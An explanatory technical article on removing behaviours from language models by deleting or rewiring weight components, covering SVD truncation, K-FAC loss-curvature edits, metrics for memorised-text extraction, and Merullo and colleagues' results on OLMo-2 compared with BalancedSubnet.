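# Removing specific behaviours from neural networks by deleting or editing components of their weights

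## Removing a behaviour by deleting part of a weight matrix

Weight-component editing changes a trained neural network's behaviour by altering its parameters directly, without further training. The method is to write a weight matrix, one of the network's large tables of numbers, as a sum of simpler matrices, find which of these a behaviour depends on, and delete or change them. Most of the experiments use language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The usual target is a passage that the model memorised in training and reproduces word for word, which raises copyright and privacy problems. Other targets are as small as one stock completion in a line of code.

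The technique grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms that networks learn. If a behaviour sits in a separable piece of the weights, deleting that piece should remove the behaviour without affecting others. Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition.

### Reading one direction, writing another

A language model represents each token at each layer as a vector, a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Both parts mostly multiply activations by weight matrices, with simple nonlinear functions in between. A matrix W takes an input vector x and returns an output vector Wx.

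The simplest matrix that does anything at all has rank one. It is the product u v^T of two vectors, and it acts on an input in two steps:

(u v^T) x = (v·x) u

The dot product v·x comes first, a single number that measures how much of x lies along v. The output is then u, scaled by that number. So the component reads the direction v and writes the direction u, and it does nothing to an input perpendicular to v. Every weight matrix is a sum of such rank-one components, and deleting one of them has an exact effect on the matrix's output:

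(W − u v^T) x = Wx − (v·x) u

A matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to see this at work.

```
W = [3 1] = [2 2] + [ 1 -1]
    [1 3]   [2 2]   [-1  1]
              A         B
```

A has v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 2), so it responds to the sum of the two input numbers. B has v = (1, −1) and u = (1, −1), so it responds to their difference. Deleting B leaves the output for the input (1, 1) at (4, 4), because the difference is zero. The output for (1, −1) came entirely from B, so it changes from (2, −2) to (0, 0). Both A and B contribute to the output for (1, 0), which changes from (3, 1) to (2, 2).

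Activations in a real network are seldom exactly perpendicular to any given direction, so nearly every input is of the mixed kind. The effect on inputs that ought to be left alone depends on whether v·x stays small for them and whether later layers react to the difference. Later layers may not react. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that a component can interact strongly with the activations at its own layer and have its effect suppressed in later layers.

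Deleting a component is called ablation. An editor can delete it permanently, or for a single forward pass (one run of the network on one input) to test what it contributes on that input. Partial ablation multiplies the component by a number between 0 and 1. The other operation, rewiring, keeps v and replaces u, so the same inputs trigger the component but it produces a different output. If B writes (−1, 1) instead of (1, −1), the input (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), while (1, 1) still gives (4, 4). Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, rewire a language model by swapping what pairs of components write, aiming to make it complete "import numpy as" with "pd", the usual abbreviation for a different library.

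### Infinitely many sums, one matrix

Nothing forced the split into A and B. The same W is also the sum of its two columns, each padded with zeros, and both of those pieces have rank one as well:

```
W = [3 0] + [0 1]
    [1 0]   [0 3]
```

Deleting "the second component" means something quite different here.

| Input | Original W | B deleted | Second column deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | (3, 1) |
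| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (3, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

A weight matrix W can be written as a sum of matrices in infinitely many ways. For example, we can add any matrix C and its negative, −C, to the sum, and the total is still W. Deleting C will then do damage, but that damage tells us nothing about the network. An ablation is informative only if the deleted piece corresponds to something the network does. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) points out that the weights alone do not specify which pieces those are.

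*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most obvious way to split a network, neuron by neuron, gives a perfectly accurate description that is far longer than necessary, and that single neurons tend to serve several unrelated functions. The paper gives a hypothetical example of a better component, the stored fact that the sky is blue. This fact might be implemented across many neurons in several layers and still correspond to one direction in the space of all the network's parameters. Deleting the parameters along that direction should change the output only on inputs that use the fact.

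A bad decomposition can pass the obvious checks, as a construction by Bushnaq and colleagues shows. It has one component for each training input, which by itself reproduces the network's output on that input, and a final component equal to the original weights minus the sum of the others. The components sum exactly to the original weights, and only one is needed for each training input. But they amount to a lookup table of the training data, and someone could build them without looking inside the network.

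A milder form of this occurs in practice. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a model using only the two prompts they cared about. The resulting components reproduced the model's output on those prompts, but deleting any one of them had large side effects on other text. This happened because activations from a few prompts cover only a small part of the space of possible activations, and the prompts did not constrain the read vectors in directions outside that part.

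### Sorting by size: the singular value decomposition

The simplest principled choice is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes

W = σ₁ u₁v₁^T + σ₂ u₂v₂^T + …

Here the u's are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the v's. The σ's, called the singular values, are non-negative and ordered from largest to smallest. A and B above are the SVD of W, with singular values 4 and 2. Computing the SVD is routine and requires only the matrix, not any data. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the sum of the r largest components is the closest to W among all matrices of rank r. The smallest components are therefore the natural ones to delete if the goal is to stay close to W.

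*The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023) showed that deleting the smaller components of a weight matrix can improve a model's accuracy as well as save space. Its method, layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), picks one kind of weight matrix in one layer and keeps only its largest components. A search over the kind of matrix, the layer and the fraction of components to keep finds the edit that helps most. On GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, reducing a single layer raised accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions, from 13.3% to 24.1%, but made the model slightly worse at predicting text in general.

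The gains were mostly on facts that occur rarely in the training data. To see what the deleted components had contributed, Sharma and colleagues ran the model with only those small components left in the matrix. It answered with a wrong entity of the right kind, or with words like "the" and "of". They hypothesise that the full matrix holds several conflicting answers that combine to produce a generic word, and that deleting the small components allows the model to give the right answer. The search makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because it needs to find only one favourable place to cut among many. On another question set, HotPotQA, even the best edit left GPT-J's score almost unchanged (19.6% before, 19.5% after).

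Small components can carry information that a model uses. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared the singular values of three pretrained models with those expected of random matrices. In several matrices, both the largest and the smallest values departed from the random pattern, and the read directions of the smallest lined up with directions in which the activations vary. Removing small singular values made the models' predictions worse, and the damage was much greater after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) than before it. Staats and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values matter.

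A singular value measures how strongly a component would amplify an input lying along v, but not how often such inputs occur or what later layers do with the result. Newer methods take this information into account. One uses activations and gradients on real text to estimate how sensitive the model's loss is to each component. Another trains the components themselves so that most of them can be off on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their version to an SVD that has more components than the matrix's rank and groups them by their downstream effects.

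Deleting a weight component is also narrower than two better-known interventions. Ablating a neuron sets one entry of an activation vector to zero, which removes the effect of a whole column of the next matrix, whatever mixture of functions that column served (the last column of the table above). Ablating an activation direction removes v from the activations, so nothing that reads those activations can use v. Deleting u v^T removes only the link from v to u in one matrix. Other matrices can still read v, and so can other components of the same matrix if their read directions overlap with it. In an SVD the read directions never overlap, so within that single matrix, deleting a component has the same effect as removing its v from the input.

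### What to ask of an edit

Three questions apply to every edit, however its author found the component. Has the behaviour gone? What else changed? Does the behaviour come back?

A standard test of whether memorised text has been removed splits a passage from the training data into a prefix and a suffix. The model receives the prefix and continues it by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. If it produces the suffix exactly, the passage counts as memorised verbatim. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) calls this measure discoverable extraction and credits it to Carlini and colleagues. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) use prefixes of 64 tokens and suffixes of 48 for passages from a model's training corpus (one paragraph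 of the paper swaps the two lengths). For famous historical quotations, they test only the last 8 tokens.

Exact match is the share of suffixes that the model reproduces without error. The score starts near 100% because the test passages are ones the unedited model recites. One changed comma counts as success, so an edit can lower the score while leaving a passage almost intact. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found no single internal representation of a prompt that carries the whole memorised sequence. A model may store only some of the tokens and fill in the others from its general language ability, so it can still produce most of a passage when its memory of that passage is partly damaged.

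Edit distance measures these near misses. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into another. Here it is counted in tokens and divided by the length of the suffix, so zero means perfect recitation. Merullo and colleagues also report a loose accuracy, under which a passage still counts as recited if the distance is at most a quarter of the suffix length (12 tokens out of 48, or 2 out of 8).

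Tests with short suffixes can also mistake prediction for memorization. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, ran the prefix test on Wikipedia passages that a model had seen in training and on comparable ones that it had not. With 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced the unseen passages about 24% as often as the seen ones, which it must have done by prediction alone. An 8-token test has the same problem, although Merullo and colleagues argue that quotations have such fixed wording that an exact match is some evidence of memorization.

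Failing to extract a passage with greedy decoding is weaker evidence than succeeding, because greedy decoding follows a single path and a suffix that never appears on it may still have a substantial probability under random sampling. The text around the prefix also matters. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tracks which individual passages become extractable, and which stop being extractable, when the prompt includes surrounding context.

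Establishing what else an edit changed is harder, because the edit could affect anything the model can do. An edit's specificity is the degree to which it alters only the intended behaviour, and researchers use several measures to assess it.

Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, and lower is better. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the GPT-J experiment, perplexity rose from 4.8 to 5.0 after the cut to the MLP input matrices. Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text, split into tokens the same way.

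KL divergence compares the edited model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the text. For original next-token probabilities p and edited probabilities q, it is the sum over all tokens of p log(p/q), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the original puts 0.9 on one token and 0.1 on another, and the edited model puts 0.5 on each, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). An edit that improves some predictions and worsens others can leave perplexity unchanged, but both changes increase KL divergence.

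An average over ordinary text can hide severe damage that occurs in only a few places, so Vigouroux and Sharkey also report the 99th percentile over more than 100,000 tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the 20 tokens on either side of the edited behaviour separately from the rest of the data. Merullo and colleagues use nDCG@10, a coarser measure than KL divergence, which scores the overlap between the two models' ten most likely next tokens and gives more weight to the top places.

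Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right on a fixed test of a skill such as arithmetic or factual recall, often given as a percentage of the unedited model's score. It can reveal the loss of a particular skill that barely affects perplexity, but only if the test covers that skill. Accuracy can also improve while loss gets worse. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, which involved predicting a person's gender from a short biography, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5%, but its loss, which also reflects how much probability the model gave the right answer, increased.

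Finally, a removed behaviour may return after the test, which researchers call relearning. To check for this, they train the edited model further, on the removed material or on something unrelated, and then repeat the original test. Merullo and colleagues did not run this check. They do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they think memorised text would probably resurface after more tuning.

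## How loss curvature separates memorised text from shared computation

Loss curvature measures how much a component matters to the model's predictions, which singular values do not. In their curvature edit, Merullo and colleagues estimate how sensitive a model's predictions are to each component of a weight matrix, averaged over a large sample of text, and delete the components with the lowest sensitivity. They reason that computation shared by many inputs has high average curvature, while the weights behind one memorised passage matter for almost no other input and so have average curvature near zero.

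### The Hessian and the Fisher matrix

The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, and training reduces the average loss over many tokens. At the end of training the slope of this average is close to zero in every direction, so the effect of a small change in the weights depends mainly on how fast the slope changes. Write all the weights as one long vector and a change to them as δ. Then

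change in loss ≈ ½ δ^T H δ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that holds the second derivative of the loss for every pair of weights. For a direction d of length 1, the curvature along d is d^T H d. A step of 0.1 along d adds about 0.01 to the loss if the curvature is 2, but only about 0.0001 if it is 0.02. The eigenvectors of H are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. These directions do not interact, so a step that combines several of them increases the loss by the sum of the increases along each one.

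The Hessian is far too large to compute for a language model. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so its Hessian has 256 trillion entries. Its curvatures can also be negative, which makes them awkward to rank. Researchers therefore often work with a related matrix, the Fisher information matrix:

F = E[s s^T]

Here s is the gradient of the loss on one token, meaning its slope with respect to each weight, and E averages over input texts and over next tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. The curvature along d is then E[(s·d)²], which cannot be negative because it is an average of squares. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) note in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that a small weight change δ shifts the model's predictions by a KL divergence of about ½ δ^T F δ. The weights can therefore move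 a little along a flat direction without changing the predictions.

Drawing the next token from the model's predictions, instead of using the one in the text, makes the squared slope of the loss match its curvature on average. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the model gives the first a probability p of 0.9. The second derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) is p(1 − p) = 0.09, whichever token comes next. The squared slope is 0.01 if the first token comes next and 0.81 if the second does. Drawing tokens in the model's own proportions gives an average of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which equals the second derivative. Using the token in the text gives either 0.01 or 0.81.

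Martens and Grosse (2015), in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*, call the version with real tokens the empirical Fisher and warn against it, because it lacks the true Fisher's close relation to the Hessian. The Hessian averages the second derivatives of the loss over the labels in the data, and the true Fisher averages them over labels drawn from the model, so the two agree to the extent that the model's predictions match the data. Sampling labels from the model also makes it possible to estimate an image classifier's curvature from unlabelled images.

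### K-FAC: two small matrices in place of a huge one

The Fisher matrix has as many entries as the Hessian. Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (K-FAC), which Martens and Grosse designed to speed up training, makes the Fisher matrix manageable by treating each weight matrix separately and using the structure of its gradient.

For one token, let a be the activation vector that enters the matrix W, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to W's output. The gradient with respect to W itself is then g a^T, a rank-one matrix. The slope of the loss along a component u v^T is (u·g)(v·a). In other words, it is the loss's sensitivity to movement along u in the output, multiplied by the amount of v in the input. Squaring this and averaging over tokens gives the exact Fisher curvature of the component:

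E[(u·g)² (v·a)²]

K-FAC replaces the average of the product with the product of the averages:

E[(u·g)²] × E[(v·a)²] = (u^T G u) (v^T A v)

where G = E[g g^T] and A = E[a a^T]. The standard notation is F ≈ G ⊗ A. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. For the matrix with 16 million weights, G and A have 16 million entries each.

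This form also gives a set of rank-one components. If u_i is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ_i, and v_j is an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ_j, then the component u_i v_j^T is an eigenvector of the approximate Fisher matrix, with curvature λ_i μ_j. The eigenvalue μ_j is large when activations often have a large part along v_j, and λ_i is large when the loss is sensitive to changes in the output along u_i.

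Martens and Grosse call the replacement "a major approximation" and doubt that it becomes exact under any realistic assumptions. It amounts to assuming that the activation products and the gradient products are statistically independent. In a small network they trained to classify handwritten digits, the approximation still captured the coarse structure of the exact matrix. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that the method has many variants and is hard to test, which makes errors in the code easy to miss.

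K-FAC underestimates the curvature of components used for memorised text. Suppose a component's input direction appears in one token in 1,000, the loss depends on its output only on that token, and both squared terms equal 10 there. The exact curvature is 100/1,000 = 0.1, but K-FAC gives (10/1,000) × (10/1,000) = 0.0001. A component with both squares equal to 1 on every token has a curvature of 1 by either calculation. So K-FAC can rank a rarely used component much lower than its exact curvature would. This helps an edit aimed at memorised passages, but it also lowers the ranking of any other computation that is equally rare and specific.

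Merullo and colleagues estimate A and G for the three weight matrices of each MLP in OLMo-2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model with public training data. They use about 20 million tokens of training text, in sequences of 512 tokens.

### Sharp on one example, flat on average

Earlier research associated memorisation with high curvature. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, by Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, proposed the curvature of the loss around a training example as a measure of how far a network has memorised it. Averaged over the course of training, this curvature agreed with existing memorisation scores for popular image datasets. The usual explanation is that a network that has memorised an example depends on recognising that exact input, so a small disturbance breaks the recognition and the loss jumps. This line of work disturbs the input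 rather than the weights, a difference that Merullo and colleagues consider unimportant for the argument.

The curvature edit deletes low-curvature components because it averages curvature over a whole dataset, and a direction in which the loss curves very sharply on one example can be nearly flat on average. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| What the direction serves | Curvature where it is in use | Share of examples that use it | Average curvature |
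|---|---|---|---|
| One memorised passage | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| A mechanism shared by all text | 1 | all | 1 |
| A memorised passage with many copies | 100 | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| A general skill that text seldom calls for | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.01 |

The memorised passage has 100 times the curvature of the shared mechanism when measured on its own example, but only a tenth as much when averaged over all examples. Real passages are even rarer than the one in this example. A test passage of 112 tokens, including prefix and suffix, makes up fewer than 6 tokens per million in a sample of 20 million, if it is in the sample at all.

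The flattening is better described as dilution than as cancellation. Merullo and colleagues say that the sharp directions of different examples point different ways and "largely cancel" in the average, but this cannot be literally true of the Fisher matrix. Each example contributes (s·d)² to the curvature along d, where s is the example's gradient, and these contributions cannot offset one another because none is negative. Gradients can cancel if they are averaged before squaring, but the Fisher matrix is computed by squaring first. Bernstein and colleagues write the matrix as an average of one matrix per example. If each memorised example has its own direction, unrelated to the others, then averaging over a dataset of size |D| shrinks its contribution by a factor of about |D|.

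Under cancellation, memorised directions would be flat on average no matter how sharp or common they were. Under dilution, average curvature is sharpness multiplied by frequency, which explains the last two rows of the table. A passage with enough copies in the training data can rank above shared mechanisms and survive the edit, while a rare but general skill can rank below a memorised passage and be lost. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, an explainer from Goodfire, where Merullo and colleagues did the work, accordingly describes the low-curvature end as memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns".

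High confidence lowers the curvature further. In the two-token case above, p(1 − p) falls from 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 to about 0.001 at 0.999. A model reciting a memorised passage predicts each token with near certainty, so the passage may contribute little Fisher curvature even on its own tokens, unless small weight changes move the logits a great deal.

### The edit, step by step

For each weight matrix W, the edit works as follows.

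1. Run the model on sample text, draw next tokens from its predictions, and accumulate A from the activations entering W and G from the gradients at its output.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of both. Let U_A have the eigenvectors v_j as its columns and U_G the eigenvectors u_i.
3. Compute the coefficients C = U_G^T W U_A. The entry C_ij is how much W writes along u_i when it reads v_j. The sum of all the components C_ij u_i v_j^T is exactly W, so nothing has changed yet.
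4. Give each pair (i, j) a curvature mass of λ_i μ_j. The total mass is the sum of the λ's times the sum of the μ's.
5. Go through the pairs in descending order of mass, keeping each one, until those kept hold at least a fraction ρ of the total. Set every other coefficient to zero.
6. Add up the remaining components to get the new matrix, and put it in the model in place of W.

As an example, let λ = (4, 1) and μ = (10, 0.5), and let W be the matrix from the previous section, with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). To keep the arithmetic simple, let the eigenvectors be the coordinate axes, so that C = W. The total mass is 5 × 10.5 = 52.5.

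| Component | Coefficient | Curvature mass | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁v₁^T | 3 | 4 × 10 = 40 | 76.2% |
| u₂v₁^T | 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 95.2% |
| u₁v₂^T | 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 99.0% |
| u₂v₂^T | 3 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 100% |

With ρ = 0.6 the edit keeps one pair, with ρ = 0.9 two, and with ρ = 0.99 three:

```
original    ρ = 0.6    ρ = 0.9    ρ = 0.99
 [3 1]       [3 0]      [3 0]      [3 1]
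 [1 3]       [0 0]      [1 0]      [1 0]
```

The fraction ρ is the share of total curvature that the edit keeps. Here a quarter of the components hold three quarters of the curvature, so ρ = 0.6 keeps fewer than a quarter of the components. Merullo and colleagues tried values from 0.6 to 0.9 and settled on 0.6 for two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. Estimating the curvature doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used one to choose the layers and ρ.

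With ρ = 0.99, the edited matrix still reads v₂ but no longer writes the result along u₂. This is because the edit deletes pairs of input and output directions, not whole directions. The edited matrix can therefore keep its full rank, as Merullo and colleagues report theirs do, whereas truncating a singular value decomposition always lowers the rank.

The coefficients play no part in the selection. In the example the last component has a coefficient of 3, as large as any in the matrix, and it is the first to go. A more extreme matrix makes the contrast with singular values plain:

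```
W = [1  0]
    [0 10]
```

In one example, a weight matrix has two components, with singular values 10 and 1. Cutting the matrix to one component by singular value keeps the component with value 10. The curvature edit with ρ = 0.6 keeps the other component instead, because its mass is 40 and the mass of the component with value 10 is only 0.5.

Choosing components by curvature alone does not always do the least damage, even according to the curvature estimate. Deleting a coefficient C_ij moves the weights by C_ij along that component, so the predicted rise in loss is ½ C_ij² λ_i μ_j. For the coefficient of 10 this is ½ × 100 × 0.5 = 25, and for the coefficient of 1 it is ½ × 1 × 40 = 20. Someone who only wanted to compress the matrix with the least harm would therefore delete the 1. Merullo and colleagues accept some extra damage because they want to separate widely used directions from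 narrowly used ones.

### How the bands respond to memorised and clean text

Before deleting anything, Merullo and colleagues checked whether memorised text depends more on the flat end of the spectrum. They ran OLMo-2 7B on passages it recites and on other, "clean" text. For each weight matrix, they compared how much of the incoming activation from each kind of text lies along the eigenvectors v_j of A, grouped into bands by curvature. This test covers only the reading side of the components.

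At the input to the MLP in layer 22, the 50% of directions with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to clean text. The 10% with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to clean text. Across the bands in between, the response to clean text grew steadily relative to memorised text as curvature rose.

Singular vectors separated the two kinds of text in a few places, including the last layer and one of the MLP matrices near layer 20, but without this ordering. In the last layer, the *largest* singular directions favoured memorised text by 26%, so deleting the smallest would have removed the wrong directions there.

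These are differences of degree. A band that responds 23.1% more strongly to memorised text still responds to clean text at about 81% of that strength, so deleting it also changes how the model processes ordinary text. Part of the difference may come from the kind of text rather than from memorisation. Many of the memorised passages that Merullo and colleagues print are web boilerplate, HTML tutorials or runs of numbers, which would probably activate unusual directions even if the model hadn't memorised them.

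An image experiment avoids that second problem. Merullo and colleagues trained vision transformers (transformers that classify images) with 86 million parameters on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, after giving 10% of the training images random labels. No general rule predicts a random label, so the network can learn it only by memorising the image. The images were also chosen at random, so the memorised and clean ones do not differ in kind. In the last layer, the 10% of directions with the highest curvature responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to memorised ones. The singular vectors of the same network showed no such pattern.

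In vision transformers, the size of the effect depends on weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Across otherwise identical models trained with weight decay from 0.05 to 0.6, more decay generally separated the bands more sharply, with a large jump at about 0.3, the standard setting for this architecture. Singular vectors also separated somewhat better, but much less sharply. Merullo and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that weight decay lowers the effective rank of a network's matrices. One plausible mechanism is that decay removes weight from directions that the training data rarely uses, except where a memorised example depends on that weight. The researchers did not repeat the test on language models, so the numbers for OLMo-2 come from a single training recipe.

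### Exact curvature in smaller networks

Bernstein and colleagues tested the same idea without K-FAC, by computing the exact Fisher matrix of each layer in networks small enough to allow it. They trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and added 500 images of pure noise with arbitrary labels. These made up 1% of the training set, and the network learned all of them. Bernstein and colleagues then kept only the part of one layer's weights that lay along its k highest-curvature directions. (The exact directions need not have rank one, unlike K-FAC's.)

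In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for nearly full accuracy on both seen and unseen photographs, while the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. Guessing would give about 10%, so some of the memorisation remained. In the last layer, keeping more directions raised accuracy on photographs and noise images together, so no number of directions separated the two.

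They also measured dilution directly using the participation ratio, roughly the fraction of examples that contribute to the curvature of a given direction. It equals 1 if all n examples contribute equally and 1/n if only one does. In the first layer, the ratio fell by about a factor of ten from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images dominated the flattest, as the dilution account predicts.

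Bernstein and colleagues also tested corrupting 10% of the labels instead of adding noise images. Unlike the noise images, the mislabelled photographs contributed to the curvature in the same proportion as the correct examples across the whole spectrum. This is understandable, since a photograph of a dog labelled "truck" still contains the features that make other dogs recognisable. However, keeping only the high-curvature directions shifted some of the mislabelled images back to their true class, so curvature can separate memorised labels to a degree even where the participation ratios show no difference.

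The separation depended on the data used to estimate the curvature. In the penultimate convolutional layer, it was clear when the researchers computed the Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images only, and weaker when they included corrupted examples. When they ranked directions across all layers together, the separation broke down unless they excluded the corrupted examples. Merullo and colleagues use ordinary training text without such filtering, but any one memorised passage makes up far less than 10% of it, which should limit the problem.

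In a third experiment, Bernstein and colleagues trained small transformers on a limited set of linear rules, which the models had to infer from examples in the prompt. The models first learned to handle new rules, then partly lost this ability as they memorised the training rules. Keeping only the high-curvature part of the MLP in the second of three blocks restored about half of the lost ability but worsened performance on the memorised rules. Doing the same to any other layer worsened performance on both new and memorised rules.

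They also solved a simplified case mathematically, which shows when useful information is lost along with the memorised part. A linear model learns from n examples with partly corrupted labels. Its inputs consist of r informative features and d "barcode" features, random numbers that predict nothing but allow the model to tell training examples apart. The fitted model uses the barcodes to reproduce some of the label noise, so deleting their weights afterwards reduces the expected error on new examples by

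(variance of the label noise) × d / (n − r − d − 1)

If n − r is 1,000 and d is 250, the reduction is about a third of the noise variance.

This calculation assumes that the editor knows which features are barcodes. An editor using curvature has to infer this from the data, and in a linear model the curvature of a weight is the variance of the feature it multiplies. Each barcode feature has variance 1. An informative feature can be distinguished from them only if its variance exceeds 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.5 with these numbers. Below that, its direction mixes with the barcode directions, and removing the low-curvature directions removes both. The best place to cut therefore depends on how much noise the model has fitted, and when few labels are wrong it is best to cut nothing.

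### Where the curvature estimate is weakest

Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they only approximate the curvature and that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues may be numerically unstable. They say this instability does not affect the edit, though it may affect other analyses. That is reasonable, because the edit deletes the flattest components regardless of how they rank among themselves. They also apply K-FAC to each weight matrix separately, so it cannot detect when two components in different layers are harmless to delete individually but harmful to delete together. Bernstein and colleagues also ignore interactions between layers.

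Curvature can strictly predict the effects of only very small weight changes, while the deletion makes a large one by setting thousands of coefficients to zero. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that networks may have many directions along which even large weight changes barely affect the predictions, but they leave the question to future work.

Flatness also does not show what a component does. Merullo and colleagues accept that an uncommon direction might belong to a precise and sophisticated mechanism rather than a memorised pattern, and their edit reduces accuracy in both arithmetic and recitation.

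## What the curvature edit removes and what it damages

After the curvature edit, OLMo-2 7B recites about 3% of the memorised passages in a test set, down from nearly all of them. It also solves about a third fewer school maths problems. Merullo and colleagues measured both effects, repeated the recitation test on a one-billion-parameter model from the same family, and compared the edit with two other ways of removing memorised text. They also tried it on an image classifier, where memorisation is much easier to tell apart from everything else.

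### Test passages and rival methods

Merullo and colleagues searched Dolma, a public corpus of training text, for passages that the 7B model recites, meaning that its top choice was correct for all 48 suffix tokens. They removed near-duplicates, such as code comments from a common template, and kept 1,000 passages, half for tuning the methods and half for testing them. They also tested the methods on 512 historical quotations that they had not used for tuning.

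According to Goodfire's explainer, both BSN and the curvature edit had been trained on the Dolma test passages, but this contradicts the paper's appendix. The quotations are therefore the safer test, because according to both sources, neither method had used them.

The main competing method is BalancedSubnet (BSN), which Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. BSN switches off individual weights instead of components. It needs a forget set of passages the model should stop reciting and a retain set of ordinary text. Training adjusts a mask over the MLP weights so that the loss rises on the forget set and stays low on the retain set. In tests by Sakarvadia and colleagues, BSN removed memorised text better than the other methods while preserving performance on the target tasks. Merullo and colleagues started from the original code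 and searched a wider range of settings than Sakarvadia and colleagues recommend, so they do not seem to have put BSN at a disadvantage.

They also tried truncating the SVD. Their best version edited only layer 21, pruning half the components of the "gate" matrix and 0.5% of the components in the other two MLP matrices. The curvature edit changes the gate and "up" matrices, the two applied to the MLP's input, in layers 23 to 25 of 32, and keeps 60% of the curvature mass.

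All of these methods relied on known memorised passages. BSN learned its mask from them, while the curvature edit used them only to choose its settings, in a search over single layers and combinations of up to three layers. Applying the edit to a new model would still require some memorised passages for tuning, so the method is not fully unsupervised. Merullo and colleagues hope that a better understanding will make these passages unnecessary.

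### Recitation after the edit

"Loose" in this table is the share of quotations that the model still reproduces with at most two of the eight tokens wrong.

| Model and edit | Dolma, exact | Quotations, exact | Quotations, loose | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 19.04 |
| 7B, curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 23.8% | 22.84 |
| 7B, truncated SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 30.4% | 22.49 |
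| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, unedited | 98.5% | 98.5% | 99.0% | 23.19 |
| 1B, curvature edit | 2.8% | 27.7% | 39.9% | 26.53 |
| 1B, truncated SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 48.5% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 66.0% | 25.41 |

Every method nearly eliminates exact recitation of the Dolma passages, but they differ in how they affect quotations. BSN fits its mask to a list of passages and leaves most quotations intact, while the curvature edit uses no list and suppresses most of them. The curvature edit therefore suits a developer who wants a model to stop reciting anything, but not one who wants to remove a single book and keep Shakespeare, because it cannot target particular texts.

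After the curvature edit, the average edit distance on Dolma rises from 0.002 to 0.70 of the suffix length, so most outputs have moved well away from the original. This is stronger evidence of a large change than the exact scores, which could exaggerate it because one wrong token is enough to fail a suffix. If each token independently had a 93% chance of being correct, only about 3% of 48-token suffixes would be perfect.

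BSN's average distance is even higher, at 0.86, but this does not mean better forgetting. In seven of the ten samples that Merullo and colleagues print from memorised prompts, the BSN-edited 7B model repeats the word "measure" over and over. It does the same on some harmless prompts, such as one asking for the opposite of "up". The curvature-edited model usually writes something plausible instead. For example, it follows an Emily Dickinson line about heaven with a new line that passably imitates her style.

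In the samples, the edited 7B model still recites the parable of the pearl from Matthew's gospel and the opening of the US Constitution. Both exist in a great many copies, which should protect them from the edit. But the model can no longer recite the witches' chant from *Macbeth*, which is also common, and gets stuck on "toil and trouble". In the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, it inserts the word "London" after "Privet Drive" and then continues with the original text, which an exact-match test would count as successful removal.

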